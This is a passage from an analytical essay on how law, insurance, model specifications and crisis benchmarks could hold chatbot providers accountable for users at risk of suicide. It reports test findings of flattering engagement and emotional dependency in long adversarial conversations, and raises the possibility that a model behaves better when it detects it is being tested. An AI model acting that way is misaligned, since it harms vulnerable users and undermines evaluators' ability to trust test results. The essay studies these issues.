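Other writers start from the law on agents, people who act on someone else's behalf. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that companies routinely add their own instructions to what a user types, and cites an example from OpenAI's rules in which a model declines to provide information about a competitor's product. It suggests training AI agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law. This kind of loyalty could be dangerous for a suicidal user who asks for help hiding his plans from his wife. Erickson instead proposes a duty to serve the user's interests, which would not require the chatbot to obey such a request.

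### Liability without fault in the European Union

The European Union makes companies liable for defective products whether or not they were careless or disloyal. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules in December 2026. It covers software however people get it, including through the cloud, so a provider can't avoid liability by calling its chatbot a service. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* notes an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

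An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant's account is likely. These rules would help a family that can't see how a provider trained its model.

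Users can claim for psychological harm only if it is "medically recognised", according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A user who develops depression that needs treatment could claim, but one who is only lonelier than before could not. If symptoms emerge slowly, the right to claim can last 25 years.

The directive deals with two difficulties that American plaintiffs face. It bars companies from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, so a $100 cap in the terms of service would have no effect on these claims. It also keeps manufacturers responsible for defects in updates they control.

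Liability is less clear when a chatbot expresses sympathy and does nothing else. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so a provider could argue that a bad reply is only information. The user's lawyers could answer that the defect is the software's tendency to leave out a referral. They would still have to show that a referral would probably have made a difference, unless the court presumed it. The directive gives providers a financial reason to build in protective action but doesn't require it.

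### Insurers as guarantors

A right to compensation is worth little if the provider has no money. An insurer can pay in its place, and can make harm less likely by inspecting the provider and basing the premium on the results.

In the earlier example, a provider expected to pay $25 million a year for failing to adopt a safer design. Suppose an insurer charges it $30 million to take over that risk, but only $12 million if the chatbot connects users in danger to a staffed crisis line. If the connection costs $15 million a year, the provider saves $3 million by adding it. The connection would also reduce claims against an uninsured provider, but malpractice claims take about five years to close, while the premium is due this year. If the premium didn't depend on safety, insurance would weaken the provider's incentive to make the chatbot safer.

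Insurers have been withdrawing coverage for AI. Companies could once hope that ordinary policies covered it because the policies didn't exclude it. Fenwick, a law firm, explains that insurers now prefer to include or exclude AI explicitly, and more often exclude it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Carrier Management (2026). A suicide would normally count as bodily injury, so a counseling practice with this exclusion might have to pay out of its own funds for a death linked to its chatbot.

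LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers all have approval. Insurers with approval may not add the exclusion to every policy, and a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects that to depend partly on what customers accept when they renew. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy. The closest of these to malpractice cover is errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes.

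Insurers have good reason to be cautious about chatbots. If 1,000 counselors each have a 1% chance of causing a $1 million claim in a year, their insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If one chatbot replaces them all and has a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes 1,000 such claims, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It therefore has to keep far more money in reserve and charge higher premiums.

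AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes a specialist policy from Chaucer and other members of the Lloyd's insurance market that covers inaccurate outputs, declining model performance and breaches of AI regulations. The harms it lists, such as defamation and leaked trade secrets, are mostly commercial.

Utah's pilot program for prescription renewals is closer to the malpractice system for doctors. Doctronic, the company that began the renewals, announced malpractice insurance for its AI system. An insurer that must pay for a wrong renewal has reason to examine how the system decides on renewals, which a patient can't do. But insurance pays only what the company legally owes, which might be nothing if a court enforced a disclaimer like the one Lazarus found.

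### A specification in place of a conscience

The earlier model of enforcement included m, the professional's own motive to act when nobody is watching. The tendencies a chatbot acquires in training serve a similar function, and they operate in the millions of conversations that no human reads. Several companies now publish specifications of the behavior they are training for.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and named care as one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. This definition describes conduct but not feeling, so it fits premise 4 well. It requires less in this respect than the American doctors' and nurses' codes, which call for compassion.

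OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Professionals use their consciences in such situations. Baier's plumber is an example, because Baier couldn't have told the plumber how to clear a drain. But a specification only states what the company wants. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that its model might not always live up to the company's ideals.

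The company can also rewrite the document. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI removed "kindness" and a section headed "love humanity" when it retired guidance on style. He thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The deletion may not change how ChatGPT treats anyone in distress, but no employer could change a nurse's conscience in an afternoon. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that companies have little independent guidance on writing these documents.

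### What crisis tests measure

A trained tendency has a large advantage over a motive because researchers can test it repeatedly. They can send a chatbot the same message a thousand times and count how often it takes protective action, without settling whether it feels anything. A client has to guess how likely a counselor is to act, because nobody can observe the counselor in the same situation that many times.

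*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, an AI model drafted a list of criteria for a good reply, and a clinician revised the list, approved it and weighted the criteria by importance. Three AI judges decided by majority whether each model's final reply met each criterion. The table gives the weighted share of criteria that the models met for five of the seven kinds of behavior.

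| Behavior | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifying the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offering resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were better at sounding compassionate than at directing people to help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinician had specified. In most of those conversations the model still offered some route to human help, but in 5.5% of them, or about 2% of all fully recognized crises, it never did.

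The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Clinician-approved reference replies scored 98.7%, but that isn't a fair measure of human performance, because an AI model drafted them from the scoring criteria before clinicians revised them. A counselor answering without the criteria would presumably score lower. The AI judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, so the scoring seems reasonably sound.

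An annex to the test, which matters more for the lonely user, contains 20 adversarial conversations with a single model, each about 40 exchanges long. Of these, 18 involved at least one violation, 15 included flattering engagement and 10 included emotional dependency. Most of the main test's conversations have only one or three user messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some users drift toward delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, which such short tests can't detect.

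A good result may also apply to only one version of a product. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide 100 times each through the companies' own apps, and again through the APIs that other developers use to build products. The chatbots directly answered 4.6% of the riskiest questions in the apps but 24.8% through the APIs. Direct answers aren't always bad, since telling someone with suicidal thoughts to call 988 counts as one. But the gap suggests that some of the protection comes from the app rather than the model, so another company's product built on the same model may lack it.

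A model that passes every test may still fail on rare occasions. If it fails at rate r, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A model that never failed in 718 conversations could therefore fail in up to about 0.4% of similar ones. That would be up to about 5,000 of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week in OpenAI's estimate. Lowering that limit to 12 people would take 300,000 tests without a failure. Computers could run that many, but the test conversations would have to resemble what real people write, and a model might behave better if it detected that it was being tested.

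Studying real conversations could fill part of the gap. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compares test results with 20,000 actual conversations on Ash, a mental health chatbot. But outsiders can do such research only if a provider gives them access, so detecting problems again depends on the company that would be at fault.

A test also imposes no penalty by itself. A specification can back an expression of concern only if someone can hold the company to it. If OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would give a crisis number in at least 99% of such conversations, an outside tester could find that it fell short, and regulators could treat the promise as deceptive. It is much harder to hold OpenAI to a description of "the behavior it is working toward", as Newsroom America paraphrases the company.

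### The candidates compared

The table compares each candidate with the five conditions for adequate backing, assuming lawmakers or companies adopt it. As of December 2026, a general fiduciary duty for chatbot providers, a therapist's duty to protect and the FDA's test of competence all appear to be only proposals.

| Candidate | Stated duty to the user | Able to act | Failures detectable | Penalty matters | Hard to disclaim |
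|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing the software | Weak: the maker answers mainly to a regulator | Yes, by changing the product | Common failures, through repeated testing | Yes, if the regulator dares to suspend a popular product | No, if the maker can call it a companion |
| Human supervision | Yes | Only in conversations that reach the supervisor in time | Partly: software chooses what she sees | Yes, she can lose her license | Partly: she and the vendor can blame each other |
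| Duty to protect | Yes, once the company knows of a danger | Yes, by alerting a contact or the police | Yes, from flags and transcripts | Yes, if courts award damages | Partly: a company may avoid looking |
| Liability under the EU directive | A right to compensation, but no order to act | Yes, through design | Mostly after an injury | Yes, if the company can pay | Yes |
| Fiduciary duty | Yes, a duty of loyalty | Yes, by changing what it trains for | Poorly, without access to internal records | Only if it exceeds the expected profit | Partly: users may consent to a conflict |
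| Insurance | No, it only covers existing duties | Indirectly, through inspections and prices | Yes, if the insurer inspects | Yes, if the premium depends on safety | No, if the policy excludes AI |
| Specification and tests | Only if the company makes a firm promise | Yes, within what the system can do | Common failures, but not the rarest | Not without a law or contract | No, the company can rewrite it |
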